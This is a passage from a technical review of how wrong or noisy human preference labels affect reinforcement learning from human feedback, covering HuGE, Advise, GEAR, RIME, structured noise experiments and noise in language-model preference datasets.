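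This also limits HuGE's protection against wrong labels. The selector's scores determine which states the agent aims for, and therefore which actions it records. In a deterministic environment, an action that reached a target once will always reach it from the same state, so the mix of recorded actions matters less. In a random environment, a selector that keeps sending the agent over the bridge adds more lucky crossings to the data. A wrong label could then lower the final success rate even though every training example is still true.

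One remedy is to keep using the labels only for exploration but change how the policy learns. In the two-room example, ordinary reinforcement learning finds the best policy when it is rewarded only for reaching the chosen target. In *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, Zhang and Stadie (2022) compared imitation with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the average future reward of each action. Q-learning did better on relabelled data. Adding imitation to Q-learning made the results worse, unless they imitated only actions that brought the agent closer to the goal, according to the Q-learning estimates.

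Paster and colleagues still trained the policy by imitation but changed the goal it was given. Their method groups attempts so that luck doesn't affect which group an attempt falls in, then labels each attempt with its group's average return. A gambler who won therefore gets the same label as one who lost. In the gambling task, their method earned the maximum of 1.0, while imitation based on each attempt's own return earned −0.02.

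### When the labels define the task

HuGE can separate the labels from the objective because a target state already defines the objective. That isn't possible when only people's comparisons define the objective, as with the simulated robot's backflips or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Neither task has a target state to give the policy at the end of training. A backflip, for example, is a way of moving that no single state describes.

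If the selector also supplied the goal, by sending the policy to the state with the highest score, the labels would again be part of the objective. If label errors gave cell 7 a higher score than cell 10, the policy would go to cell 7 and stop there, as it had learned to do. Softer sampling would not help, because the policy eventually needs a final target.

Using labels to guide exploration also gives less protection from label errors if the same labels train a reward. *SENIOR* (2025) describes a method that uses labels for both. Its exploration bonus led a simulated robot arm to spend more time around a door lock that people had preferred, while a bonus based only on the reward model's uncertainty did not. But performance fell seriously when 10% of the labels were wrong. The method still maximised a reward learned from those labels, so better exploration could not prevent their errors from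 affecting the policy.

### Policy shaping

Another way to keep inconsistent feedback out of the reward is to treat it as evidence about which action is best. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) developed this approach in *Policy Shaping* for a teacher who watches an agent and labels single actions right or wrong. These labels can be wrong in the same way as comparison labels. The method, Advise, assumes each label is correct with probability C, so the flip rate is 1 − C.

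If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is a good action is

C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

When C is 0.8, a lead of two labels gives a probability of 94%. When C is 0.55, the same lead gives only 60%, and reaching 94% takes a lead of 14 labels.

Meanwhile, the agent learns from the true reward and estimates how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the labels and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and its own experience suggests a 30% chance that left is better. If the labels imply a 94% chance, the combined probability is 87%. If the agent later becomes 99.9% sure from experience that right is better, the combined probability for left falls to under 2%, even though the labels haven't changed. The labels therefore guide the agent early in training,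 but its own experience can outweigh them later.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured total reward over 300 episodes on a scale where 0 is the result of learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible.

| Teacher | Method | Pac-Man | Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always right | Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 |
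| | Labels added to the reward | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Labels every action, right 55% of the time | Advise | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| | Labels added to the reward | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Labels half of the actions, right 80% of the time | Advise | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| | Labels added to the reward | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Even a teacher who was wrong 45% of the time helped, presumably because the teacher labelled every action and the errors averaged out. The comparison favours Advise somewhat, since it was given the true value of C, while Griffith and colleagues had tuned the other method for error-free labels. The results are totals over a fixed number of episodes, so they mostly measure learning speed.

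Adding the labels to the reward could also trap the agent in loops, like the bicycle that circled its starting point. In Pac-Man, the character moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells until the ghost came close. In Frogger, the researchers had to keep the added reward very small to avoid endless loops.

Later methods have extended direct guidance of actions. *CueLearner* (2025) trains a model on a small number of human corrections and uses it to adjust the agent's proposed actions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes policy shaping as guidance and distinguishes it from methods in which the agent maximises predicted human feedback instead of the task reward.

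Advise needs a true reward but no target state, so it can handle tasks that HuGE can't. But it gives less protection against repeated mistakes, because the agent still chooses its actions partly from the labels. If a teacher always calls the best action wrong, each new label adds evidence against it, and the agent's own experience has to outweigh a growing error. Setting C too high makes this worse. If the agent assumes that 99% of labels are correct, a lead of two "wrong" labels puts the odds against an action at 9,801 to 1. If only 80% are correct, the first two labels for a good action will both be wrong one time in 25. In the two games, assuming perfect labels sped up learning when 80% were correct, but Griffith and colleagues warn that it can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

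## What did the noise experiments with human-guided exploration show?

HuGE keeps comparison labels out of its training examples, so wrong labels should slow learning without making the final policy worse. Torne and colleagues tested this in their Four Rooms maze, where the goal is about 1.6 units from the start, with two rooms in between.

Torne and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the scripted teacher's distances at levels of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The agent needed more environment steps as the noise grew, but it learned to reach the goal within roughly 250,000 steps at every level. They report no loss of accuracy in the final policy.

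### How many labels were wrong?

The noise levels don't directly show how often the teacher was wrong, but we can estimate it. Assume that the noise level σ is a standard deviation and that the teacher draws a separate error for each state. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of σ√2. If one state is closer to the goal by Δ, the teacher picks the wrong one when the errors differ by more than Δ in the wrong direction, which has probability

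P(wrong) = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The last column of the table averages over all pairs, assuming that the states are evenly spread over distances from 0 to 1.6.

| Noise level | States 0.1 apart | States 0.5 apart | States 1.6 apart | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.02% | under 0.01% | 7% |
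| 0.3 | 41% | 12% | 0.01% | 18% |
| 1 | 47% | 36% | 13% | 36% |

Neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 apart, so at the two lowest noise levels the teacher almost never mistakes which room is closer. Its errors are in comparing states within the same room, where they matter little. Only the noise levels of 0.3 and 1 seriously test whether the agent can find its way when the teacher's comparisons are wrong. The averages are rough, because the states the teacher compared came from the last ten steps of each attempt and may not have been evenly spread.

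Even at a noise level of 1, the labels contain a lot of information. The teacher prefers the closer of two states 64% of the time when they are 0.5 apart and 87% of the time when they are 1.6 apart. These rates correspond to Bradley–Terry score gaps of 0.57 and 1.91, a ratio of 3.4, which is close to the true ratio of 3.2. With enough labels, a model fitted to the noisy teacher's answers would therefore recover both the right order and roughly the right relative distances. Uniform flips, by contrast, shrink large gaps much more than small ones.

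This also depends on the teacher drawing new errors for every comparison. Comparing the same two states, 0.5 apart, about 33 times then gives a 95% chance that most of the answers are right. If each state kept the same error throughout training, only comparisons of other nearby states could correct a wrong answer.

### What the wrong labels did to exploration

At a noise level of 1, the map of the selector's scores had three peaks. Torne and colleagues explain that the agent spent attempts on all three and learned to reach each of them, so it could still go to the goal when told to. As the noise grew, exploration became less directed and closer to choosing among visited states at random.

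In Four Rooms, random choice is a fairly good strategy. Torne and colleagues also trained an agent that used no labels and explored from the states it had visited least. Over four runs, it finished an average of 0.13 from the goal, compared with 0.02 for HuGE with clean labels. An attempt counts as a success if it ends within 0.05 of the goal, so some of these runs probably succeeded. If unguided exploration can nearly solve the maze, labels that are merely uninformative can't slow HuGE down much. Losing the guidance could do far more harm in a larger environment, but the noise test covered only Four Rooms.

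Labels that consistently point the wrong way could be worse than uninformative ones. In an experiment from Torne's master's thesis, Torne and colleagues trained the selector on labels that led the agent to the room before the final one. The agent still learned to reach the goal, but that room is on the way there, so the misleading labels guided it through most of the maze. Labels that kept leading the agent back to the first room would have been a harder test.

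The random moves at the end of each attempt seem to have been essential. When Torne and colleagues removed them, HuGE failed even without added label noise, because the agent stopped discovering new states. Hindsight relabelling without guided exploration also failed, finishing 1.15 from the goal on average.

The noise test is also small. Torne and colleagues generally used four runs per condition, and four successes are weak evidence that a method always works. If HuGE succeeded only 47% of the time at some noise level, all four runs would still succeed about 5% of the time.

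### Missing and outdated labels

Real people also skip pairs, answer late or stop answering. To imitate someone who can't judge close pairs, Torne and colleagues had the teacher answer only when the two distances differed by at least a set amount. With a minimum of 0.5, its answers were about as informative as knowing which room each state was in. The agent still made progress, but it learned more slowly as the answers became coarser. The experiment measures the effect of missing detail, because none of these labels was wrong.

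In another test, they stopped training the selector when the agent entered a particular room. The agent eventually found the goal even when training stopped in the first room, but it took longer the earlier training stopped. A selector trained on a few rooms can give useful scores in rooms it hasn't seen because it has learned a general pattern from its training positions. The random moves and the small chance of choosing the final goal also helped the agent reach the goal.

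Asking for labels less often used fewer labels but took more environment steps. Batches of 5, 20 and 100 labels led to success after similar numbers of steps, so most of the labels in the larger batches added little. Only batches of a single label did much worse.

### Comparing states or choosing a goal

An earlier method, described in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019), asks people a similar question but makes their answer the agent's goal. The agent learns to predict how many steps its policy needs to get from one state to another. From time to time, a person looks at the final states of several recent attempts and picks the one closest to what they want. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to minimise the total predicted distance to that state over each attempt. With ten human choices and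 eight hours of training, a real robot hand learned from camera images to turn a valve by 180 degrees.

Dynamical distance learning (DDL) needs no separate description of the goal, but if a person chooses wrongly, the agent immediately gets the wrong target, at least until the next choice. HuGE's selector combines many comparisons, so one mistake usually has less influence. The selector can also score states nobody has looked at, while a DDL agent has to wait for the next choice.

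The predicted distances have a weakness similar to the bridge problem in hindsight relabelling. Hartikainen and colleagues learn the distances only from pairs of states that the agent reached in the same attempt, so a risky route that takes two steps when it works counts as two steps long, however often it fails. Minimising the total distance over an attempt helps correct this, because an agent that fails on the risky route can remain far from the goal for many steps.

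Torne and colleagues compared the two uses of human feedback in Four Rooms. The agent needed 40% fewer labels with a selector than without one (the DDL-like method) when they asked for feedback every 15 or 100 episodes, and 59% fewer when they asked every 500. Without a selector, two of the four runs failed when they asked every 100 episodes, and three of the four failed when they asked every 500. If the label counts include only successful runs, the 59% figure depends on a single run of the DDL-like method.

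This comparison shows that a selector makes better use of scarce feedback. The noise level wasn't varied, so the comparison can't show which method handles wrong labels better.

### Labels from real people

In the kitchen task, the agent started with five demonstrations and learned better from the 109 volunteers' 2,678 labels than from the scripted teacher. It also did better than with about 1,600 labels from a small group of annotators, although either the larger number of labels or the wider mix of people could explain that difference.

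Torne and colleagues suggest that the volunteers may have outperformed the scripted teacher because their labels contained more information than its simple rule. The rule was based on the robot opening the sliding cabinet first, then the microwave and then the hinged cabinet. It gave no credit for opening the microwave until the sliding cabinet was open, while a person might reasonably see an open microwave as progress. Torne and colleagues didn't measure how often the volunteers were wrong, so the result doesn't show that they made few mistakes and can't be placed on the noise scale from Four Rooms.

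The volunteers were also acquaintances of the researchers and their collaborators, and 73% had a college or graduate degree. They may have been more careful than strangers working for pay.

In two further experiments, HuGE succeeded using labels from people and no demonstrations. Torne and colleagues collected 660 labels from two annotators for Four Rooms, and 2,780 from four annotators for a task in which a robot arm pushes a puck around two walls.

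Torne and colleagues then trained a small wheeled robot with an arm on two real-world tasks: picking up socks and putting them in the right place, and drawing the letter U. Each task began with five demonstrations and had one annotator, who gave about 130 labels for the socks and 150 for the drawing. The drawing task took six hours. The sock task took 20 hours according to the main text, but about 30 according to the appendix and the thesis, so the robot received only one label every 9 to 14 minutes on average during that task.

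The robot improved at both tasks, so HuGE can learn from very little feedback on real hardware. But the robot experiments included no other method for comparison and no added label errors, so they provide little evidence about how well HuGE tolerates noise.

### Would reinforcement learning have failed because of the noise?

Torne and colleagues claim that standard reinforcement learning will fail if it optimises a reward learned from noisy labels. Torne told MIT News that the agent "would take the reward function too seriously". Their main comparison tested HuGE against other methods on six simulated tasks. The table shows how far from the goal each method finished, averaged over four runs. Each task has its own distance scale, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The last two tasks are stacking three blocks in order and building a small structure from four differently shaped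 blocks.

| Task | HuGE | PPO on a learned reward | PPO on the exact reward | DDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Pushing around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 11.28 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Four-block structure | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.63 |

HuGE clearly did better than PPO trained on a learned reward. But the scripted labels used in these experiments had no added noise, so noise can't explain the difference. In Four Rooms, the learned-reward agent failed to reach the goal even with a teacher that made no deliberate mistakes.

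PPO solved both mazes when trained on the exact reward, which was the same measure of progress that the scripted teacher used to produce its labels. Something about learning the reward must therefore have caused the trouble, such as too few labels in some parts of the maze or a reward that kept changing during training.

The learned-reward agent also had a smaller policy network than HuGE, according to the training settings Torne and colleagues list. Its network had two layers of 256 and 64 units, while HuGE and PPO on the exact reward both used four layers of 300 to 600 units. Part of the gap in the mazes could therefore come from the smaller network.

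On the two block-building tasks, PPO did just as badly with the exact reward as with the learned one, so perfect labels would not have helped it there. The exact reward may have been a poor guide to the task, or PPO may have explored too little to find the right sequence of moves. Torne and colleagues point out that they did not try to refine these rewards. HuGE apparently needed less refinement, but this advantage concerns exploration and crude rewards rather than label errors.

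Torne and colleagues also trained the learned-reward method in Four Rooms with as many human labels as they had used for HuGE, and it failed. It had already failed with scripted labels, so the annotators' mistakes may not have been the reason.

The map with three peaks is still the only direct evidence about noise. Torne and colleagues don't report a matching test that trains the learned-reward method at each of the five noise levels. Such a test would need a version of the method that reaches the goal with clean labels, because the effect of noise can't be measured if the method already fails without it. The test would also be more informative in the large maze or the kitchen, where an agent exploring without guidance would probably struggle.

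Evidence from other tasks suggests that the general claim is too strong. RIME and TREND both optimised a learned reward and still did well on some robot-arm tasks with 20% and 40% of labels flipped. These results don't repeat the HuGE experiment, because both methods filtered labels, TREND also used demonstrations, and uniform flips differ from noise in a distance. But they show that a noisy learned reward can be good enough to optimise.

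### Training a robot without resets

HuGE returns the agent to its starting point after every attempt. In simulation, this takes no extra work, but a real robot needs someone or something to put the objects back. For the sock task, a mechanism pulled the socks back to their corners. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) removed the resets and found that HuGE often got trapped because its selector kept choosing states that the agent had visited but could no longer reach from where it was.

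GEAR first estimates which states the agent can reach, based on how many training examples lead from the current state to each one. It discards states with too few examples, and the selector chooses among the rest according to people's comparisons. If no states remain, the agent moves at random. After reaching the goal, the agent practises returning to the start, so one policy learns both directions.

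With scripted labels, GEAR did much better than HuGE on four simulated tasks, with four runs per task. On a pushing task, GEAR also reached far more of its chosen states, although it chose a new one every five steps while HuGE had a whole episode to reach each of its own. HuGE's resistance to bad labels therefore depends on the agent being able to return to the states the selector picks. Without resets, even a correct label can send the agent toward a state it can't reach.

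Balsells and colleagues also compared four sources of human labels in Four Rooms:

| Source | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Paid online workers | 66 | 445 |
| Volunteers, mostly from computer science and robotics | 29 | 752 |
| One person outside the field | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project | 1 | 341 |

GEAR learned successfully from all four, and the researchers found no loss of performance with non-expert labels. However, the online workers had passed a check of four questions with known answers, and the researchers had excluded 12 of the original 78 workers for failing it. The check allowed one wrong answer, so someone choosing between the two states at random would still have passed about 31% of the time. It probably removed some of the worst labels, but the remaining error rate is unknown.

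In the real world, GEAR trained a wheeled robot to cross a furnished room and a robot arm to push a bowl between two corners of a table. The first task used 453 labels from 40 online workers over eight hours, and the second used 200 labels from 22 workers in one hour. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations and improved steadily. A person still had to nudge the bowl out of a corner roughly every half hour.

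## Do people's mistakes behave like random label flips?

Random flips average out as labels accumulate, but people may make most of their mistakes on certain kinds of pairs, or all make the same mistake. Researchers check this by comparing people's answers with the ones the task's reward formula would give.

### Fifty people for every pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Their method, a variant of PEBBLE, used 100 labels in each of ten rounds. The last round came after 190,000 environment steps, and training continued to 500,000. For every pair of clips, 50 people picked the better one, called a tie or said they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. About 280,000 answers came from 2,033 people in 46 countries. A parallel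 set of runs used labels from a scripted teacher that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

The table shows each agent's true reward as a fraction of what an agent trained on the true reward earned at the same point, averaged over ten runs.

| Period | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 steps | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted teacher | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
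| 190,000 to 500,000 steps | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted teacher | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on human labels performed about as well as the others until the last round of labels. After that, they fell behind, most of all on the standing task.

Individual carelessness can't explain much of this gap. If each person independently picked the wrong clip 30% of the time, the majority of 50 would be right more than 99% of the time. Voting removes most random errors, except on pairs where people are close to guessing, so most of the remaining disagreement comes from judgments that many people in the crowd share. A project that collects one label per pair would have the random errors as well as the shared ones.

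### Why people did better at first

In the first round, the agent had no information about its task, so people and the scripted teacher labelled the same clips of nearly random movement. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on these labels alone for another 20,000 steps. They also tested whether it helps to use only the pairs people agreed on most.

| Labels from the first round | Stand | Walk | Run |
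|---|---|---|---|
| People, random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| People, pairs with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| People, pairs with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Scripted teacher | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Human labels gave better results on all three tasks, although the scripted teacher's labels were perfect by definition. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that ties are the reason. People called many of these pairs equal, while the scripted teacher always named a winner, however small the difference. A reward model trained on the scripted teacher's labels learns to separate clips that are almost equally bad.

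The crowd and the scripted teacher gave the same answer on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Every tie from the crowd counts as a mismatch, so the remaining 42% for running is not a flip rate. The mismatches also did little harm, since agents trained on either kind of label ran about equally well at this stage. Their scores were near 1 only because the agent trained on the true reward had not learned much yet either.

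Choosing the pairs with the most agreement did worse than choosing at random on two tasks and made little difference on the third. Pairs that everyone agrees on may be too obvious to teach the model much, and some may be pairs that nearly everyone called a tie. Choosing the pairs with the least agreement was worse still.

### Does judging get harder as the agent improves?

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find comparisons harder as the agent approaches the target behaviour. The β model of human error predicts this, because the differences in reward between clips shrink. Suppose a clip has 50 steps and can earn a reward of up to 1 per step. Early in training, two clips might earn 5 and 20, and a judge with β = 0.2 picks the better one 95% of the time. Later, they might earn 48 and 49, and the same judge is right only 55% of the time. The remaining differences may also be in details,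 such as posture, that are hard to see in a short video.

But the crowd's votes don't fit this explanation well. If people had been guessing more, they would have agreed less, but they agreed more. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Near the end, the crowd's labels matched the scripted teacher's less often on the walking task but slightly more often on the other two.

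If people share a standard that differs from the reward formula, they could agree with each other more while their agent scores worse under the formula. In one example, an agent trained to walk using human labels was running instead, with both feet off the ground at once.

The timing suggests another possible cause. The gap opened after the last labels had arrived, when the agent still had 310,000 steps to optimise a reward model that no longer received corrections. The agent's behaviour was moving beyond anything people had compared. The scripted labels come from a formula based on the robot's state, and a network may extend that formula to new behaviour more easily than it can extend people's impressions of a video. More rounds of human labels might have closed the gap, but the experiment didn't test this.

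### Nearly 40% wrong, and still a backflip

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME, their method for filtering out suspect labels, with five students who knew nothing about robotics. The students compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot and knew only that it was supposed to do backflips. Each student's labels trained a separate run of RIME and of PEBBLE, with 100 labels per run. The researchers mixed the clips from the two methods so the students couldn't tell which method they were training.

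Nearly 40% of the labels were wrong when measured against a hand-written reward for backflips. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. If the errors had been uniformly random flips, 100 labels would have been worth about four clean ones, which hardly seems enough to describe a backflip. On Cheetah, RIME failed when 40% of the labels were flipped at random, even with 10,000 labels.

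The students' errors therefore probably did less damage than random flips would have. They may have fallen mostly on pairs of about equal quality, or the students may have judged backflips by a different standard from the formula's. A run on the same task with 40% random flips would have made the comparison more direct.

### An error or a different aim?

Yang and colleagues checked two sets of human labels for a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, and found that 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the task's reward. They treat these contradictions as noise and see them as the main limit on their method's performance.

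Random guessing would contradict the reward about 50% of the time, so carelessness alone can't push the expected rate any higher. A small data set could still exceed 50% by chance. If people guessed on every comparison, about one in five data sets of 100 labels would have at least 55 that contradict the reward, and about one in 35 would have at least 60. If chance doesn't explain the excess, people must have been following some rule that conflicts with the reward. They might have judged the pen's final position while the reward adds up every step, as with the short-sighted judge, or they might have preferred smoother movements.

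The trained policies' scores don't settle the question. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on the first data set and 89 on the second, and a competing method scored 76 and 75. These scores would be surprising if the labels mostly favored behavior that was worse at the task. But Yang and colleagues' method also imitated the recorded movements on this task, so much of its skill could have come from the recordings.

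When a person's label contradicts a reward formula, the person may have made a careless mistake or may want something that the formula leaves out. Asking several people about the same pair would help to tell which, since a shared aim would tend to produce the same label, while careless mistakes would vary from person to person. More labels or a filter can reduce the effect of careless mistakes, but if the labels reflect what people want, correcting them to match the formula would train the wrong behaviour.

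### When the errors depend on the pair

Li and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters by giving RIME the same number of wrong labels in different places. Besides uniform flips, they used five kinds of structured noise:

- Similarity noise mostly affects clips that look alike. Li and colleagues measured the distance between clips either on the raw recordings or on a compressed version produced by a neural network.
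- Effort noise depends on the difference in joint torque between the clips.
- Boundary noise, at a 10% rate, makes every label wrong in the tenth of the pairs about which the reward model is least certain.
- Mixed noise combines boundary noise with one of the others, so the errors fall on pairs that are both uncertain for the model and similar or unstable to look at.
- Adversarial noise reverses labels where the wrong answer fits the model's prediction best, which is where RIME's filter is most likely to miss it.

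The table shows the final returns, averaged over five runs, when 10% and 30% of the labels were wrong.

| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 30% | Cheetah, 10% | Cheetah, 30% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 363 | 652 | 473 | 575 | 313 |
| Similarity, raw | 777 | 517 | 585 | 381 | 443 | 214 |
| Similarity, compressed | 884 | 663 | 601 | 369 | 402 | 230 |
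| Effort | 905 | 625 | 642 | 440 | 568 | 216 |
| Boundary | 918 | 498 | 550 | 182 | 460 | 195 |
| Boundary and raw similarity | 762 | 369 | 562 | 295 | 326 | 156 |
| Boundary and compressed similarity | 829 | 267 | 569 | 433 | 523 | 150 |
| Boundary and effort | 728 | 338 | 522 | 403 | 478 | 130 |
| Adversarial | 898 | 550 | 565 | 408 | 508 | 85 |

At 10% noise, structured errors gave a lower return than uniform ones in 20 of 24 comparisons (83%). That share was 46% at 20% noise, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. On three robot-arm tasks, structured errors were worse in all 15 comparisons at 10% noise.

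These counts overstate the evidence because they include even tiny differences. On Quadruped at 10% noise, effort noise counts as worse than uniform noise with a return of 568 against 575, although the standard deviations are 168 and 270. All eight comparisons for a task and noise level also share the same uniform result, so one lucky set of five runs can skew all eight. Li and colleagues also chose the mix of boundary and effort noise separately for each task and noise level, which probably made the mix look more harmful.

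Some differences are too large to dismiss this way. On Cheetah, with a 40% error rate in every case, RIME's return was 309 with uniform flips and 270 with errors on similar clips, but only 2 with boundary noise and almost zero with a mixture of boundary and similarity noise.

A filter designed for uniform flips can also lose its advantage. Li and colleagues compared RIME, which uses such a filter, with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which don't filter labels. RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RUNE tended to be the most stable of the four.

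### Near-ties and the decision boundary

Errors on similar clips and errors at the model's decision boundary can have very different effects, even though both can involve pairs that the model scores equally. Suppose a reward model scores a clip by adding its speed and height, but the true reward depends only on speed. If clip A has a speed of 3 and a height of 1, and clip B has a speed of 1 and a height of 3, the model scores both 4, although A is much better.

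One training step on the Bradley–Terry loss changes the weights by

step size × (1 − P) × (features of the recorded winner − features of the loser)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner, here one half. With a step size of 0.1, a wrong label for B lowers the weight on speed to 0.9 and raises the weight on height to 1.1. The correct label would have moved both weights the other way, towards the true reward.

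Another comparison pairs A with a clip C that has a speed of 2.9 and a height of 1.1. The model's prediction for this pair is just as uncertain, but a wrong label changes each weight by only 0.005, a twentieth as much, because the two clips have nearly the same features. A policy that copied C instead of A would also lose very little reward.

Two other properties of boundary noise can make it more harmful than uniform noise. First, every label on the pairs it targets is wrong, so no correct labels offset the errors. Second, RIME's filter doesn't remove these errors. When the model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, either label has a divergence of 0.69. This is below the thresholds that RIME settled on, so the filter keeps the label whether it is right or wrong. By contrast, if the model gives the correct clip a 95% chance, a wrong label has a divergence of 3.0 and the filter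 removes it.

The results don't always follow this pattern. On Quadruped, errors on similar clips were more harmful than uniform flips at all four noise levels. On Walker, boundary errors, which fall on clips the model scored alike, were less harmful than uniform flips at noise levels up to 30%. Those clips may really have been alike, in which case the boundary errors also fell on near-ties.

### An AI teacher that was wrong 46% of the time

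Li and colleagues also replaced the scripted teacher with Qwen2.5-VL, an older family of vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. The teacher described two pictures, then either chose the one closer to the goal or declined to choose. For comparison, they also trained agents on labels flipped uniformly at random at each model's error rate. In CartPole, the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and returns closer to zero are better. In the soccer task, a robot arm must push a ball into a goal, and higher returns are better.

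| Task | Size of teacher (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return with the AI's labels | Return with uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabeled almost half of the CartPole comparisons, but the agent still learned the task from its labels. Flipping the same share of labels uniformly at random ruined training, as expected, since 1,000 labels with that much random noise would be worth about seven clean ones. Most of the model's errors were on similar pictures, such as a pole leaning left and a pole leaning right at nearly the same angle. It was much more reliable on the comparisons the agent needed, where one pole was clearly more upright.

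With the two larger models, uniform flips gave better results than the AI's own errors, so mistakes on near-ties are not always less harmful. This is weak evidence, though, because Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once. On the soccer task, which no teacher solved, the models confused similar pictures and sometimes missed the ball when the goal partly hid it. One model reported the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal. Unlike an error on a near-tie, such a mistake reverses a comparison that matters a great deal.

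### How noisy are language-model data sets?

No formula measures how good a chatbot answer is, so researchers have to estimate the labels' error rate indirectly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* does this for five public data sets with Cleanlab, a program that searches for mislabelled data. Cleanlab flags a label if a model that did not train on that example confidently predicts a different one.

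| Data set | Labels from | Examples | Flagged as suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These percentages measure disagreement with a model, so they are not flip rates. The model can itself be wrong, and Cleanlab will miss any mistake that people make consistently enough for the model to learn it.

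The two highest figures may also reflect how the analysis treats the data. The paper's method scores one response at a time, but HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred. The preferred answer to a hard question can be worse than the rejected answer to an easy one. If Cleanlab scored each response separately, it could flag both labels even though people had compared both pairs correctly. The estimates are therefore poor evidence that nearly half of the comparisons in SHP are wrong.

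### What people believe about the agent

A label can also depend on what a person expects the agent to do next. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. Someone who trusts the car will prefer the cliff road because it is faster, but someone who expects it to swerve will prefer the inland road, even though neither clip shows an accident.

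*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) builds people's expectations of the agent into a version of the Bradley–Terry model. For each action in a clip, the formula measures how much better the action is than the agent's average behaviour, assuming the agent then acts as the person expects. It adds up these differences instead of the clip's rewards. Under this model, two people with the same goals can give opposite labels because they expect the agent to act differently.

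Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real answers by showing one group of people a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

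People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the probability that the one who had seen the crash gave the more cautious answers would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other person did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels is less certain.

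A labeler's wrong belief about an agent can make the agent perform worse. In one simulation, an agent that made some of its moves at random had to cross a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs, and a scripted labeler assumed a rate of random moves. When the agent made no random moves, it scored 7.9 if the labeler assumed none and 3.5 if the labeler assumed 50%. When half of its moves were random, it scored −7.4 if the labeler knew this and −8.5 if the labeler assumed none, because the labels then led it along the cliff edge. The correct belief gave the best score at three of the four levels of randomness. At the other level, 10%, the agent scored 3.1 if the labeler assumed no random moves and 1.5 if the labeler assumed the correct rate.

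Dandekar and colleagues recommend correcting such beliefs by showing labelers typical clips of the current policy before asking for comparisons, and updating the clips as the agent learns. The clips have to include the agent's failures, since a flattering selection would bias the labels in the other direction.

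## Does preference noise make language models worse?

HH-RLHF, a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, contains a question about how to study efficiently for a test. One answer is a paragraph of sensible advice, and the other is "That's a tough one." The label marks the second as better. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an example of an incorrect preference. The effect of such errors on a chatbot depends on how developers train with the labels.

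### Two ways to train on the labels

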